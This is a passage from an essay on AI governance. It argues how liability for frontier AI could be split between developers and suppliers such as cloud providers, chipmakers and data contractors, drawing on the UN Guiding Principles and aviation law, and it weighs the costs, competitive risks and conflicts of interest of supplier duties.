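When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to blame any of them for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Holding a single developer responsible avoids much of this difficulty. California's attorney general knows whom to pursue if OpenAI breaks its safety framework. If the law also required Microsoft to approve each large training run, OpenAI could point to that approval after an accident, and Microsoft could say that OpenAI had withheld the facts.

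However, this approach relies heavily on developers keeping their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the institute's index and raises the concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

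Suppliers might help verify that developers have paused training. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on well-funded companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that others could verify. OpenAI has since paused some training without such an agreement, so developers can act alone. For a wider pause, cloud records showing that large clusters had stopped training would be better evidence than each company's word. Developers that own their data centres would need outside inspections instead.

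A law can give several companies separate duties. US aviation rules make an airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even when it hires another company to repair them. The repair station holds its own certificate and can lose it for bad work. An AI law could similarly keep the developer responsible for the model and its release, even if a supplier had approved them. The cloud provider would be responsible for keeping accurate records, and the tester for keeping the test secure.

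Borderline cases would still be disputed. If someone used a customer's stolen password to steal model weights, for example, investigators would have to decide whether the customer had guarded the password badly or Microsoft had missed obvious signs of misuse. Such disputes are costly, but they already arise under private contracts, where the public may never learn the outcome.

### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

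The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a way to give companies different duties for the same harm. They apply to companies of every size and industry, although they are not a treaty and were not written for catastrophic AI risks.

A company that causes a harm should stop it and help repair the damage. A company that contributes to someone else's harm should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. If a harm is directly linked to a company's products or services only through a business relationship, the company should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The principles do not require it to repair the damage.

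John Ruggie, who developed the principles for the UN, described a continuum between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. A company's place on it depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did in response.

If the Guardian's account is right, the Israeli military's Unit 8200 carried out mass surveillance of Palestinians and Microsoft provided storage for it. A company that sold standard storage and knew nothing of its use would probably be linked to the harm. Microsoft would be closer to contributing to it if its staff had adapted the service for the surveillance or ignored clear signs of what was happening. Microsoft used its influence as the principles recommend when it disabled services in September 2025, but this did nothing for people whose calls the unit had already recorded. Whether Microsoft should help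 repair that harm depends on what it knew and did earlier.

Nobody has established that Megaspeed smuggled NVIDIA's chips to China. Even proof of smuggling would not show that NVIDIA was involved in a human rights harm, because breaking an export rule is not in itself such a harm. Investigators would also have to trace the chips to a harmful use, such as the surveillance of a minority. NVIDIA would then probably be linked to that harm, and could have contributed to it if it had kept selling despite strong warnings. It would have little influence once the chips were in use, so it would have to meet most of its responsibilities under the principles before the sale.

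If the six contractors who sued over disturbing material are right that the material harmed them, Scale AI may have caused that harm through its working conditions. The developer that ordered the data would be linked to the harm, or would have contributed to it by demanding a deadline that left no time for breaks or support. An index that covered only developers could miss the company most directly responsible.

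The UN principles fit these cases better than they fit a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because they work best when investigators can identify the victims and trace what happened. Before a catastrophe, a supplier needs to know which warning signs require action, and the terms "linked" and "contributing" do not specify those signs.

### What supplier duties would cost

Wider duties would require suppliers to learn more about their customers. A cloud provider's records of the size and timing of training runs could reveal when a developer is preparing a new model. Closer inspection could expose the developer's methods or its users' private conversations. Safety researchers could also suffer, because their tests of whether a model can attack a network may look much like real attacks. Limiting the duties to very large training runs would protect nearly all customers but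 miss most fine-tuning.

Compliance costs could also strengthen the largest suppliers. Suppose checking customers costs every cloud provider $20 million a year. At its latest quarterly rate, Azure earns about $133 billion a year, so the cost would be 0.015% of its revenue. For a provider with revenue of $500 million, it would be 4%. A rule that applied only to clusters large enough for frontier training would spare many small companies, but a small provider entering that market would still face the cost.

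The duties could give a large supplier new power over its rivals. Microsoft sells computing to Anthropic and competes with it. If the law let Microsoft delay a training run for safety reasons, it could delay a competitor's model by asking for one more document. Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether Microsoft had good reasons for asking.

Governments could also pressure suppliers. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, after a senator's staff asked the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. WikiLeaks lost its host without a court order, so it had no government decision to challenge.

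The same could happen to a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If officials could also pressure the company's cloud providers, refusing would become much riskier. Later, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could dispute it because a named department had issued it publicly. Any law under which the government can ask suppliers to cut off customers should require it to put the request in writing and give the developer a way to appeal.

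Finally, suppliers would have to judge companies in which they own shares. Microsoft would have a reason to overlook problems at OpenAI and to find them at developers in which it has no stake. NVIDIA's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic give it similar incentives. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers to disclose whether their outside evaluators have financial, governance or commercial ties to them. Nobody appears to ask suppliers the same question for a comparable index.

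This conflict is much worse if suppliers must decide whether a developer is safe than if they must only report facts. Microsoft could tell a regulator that OpenAI had used 29,000 chips for 100 days without giving an opinion on the model. Microsoft might still leave something out, so an outside auditor would need to compare its reports with its invoices and electricity use. The regulator, which owns no shares in OpenAI, could then ask the developer for its safety tests.
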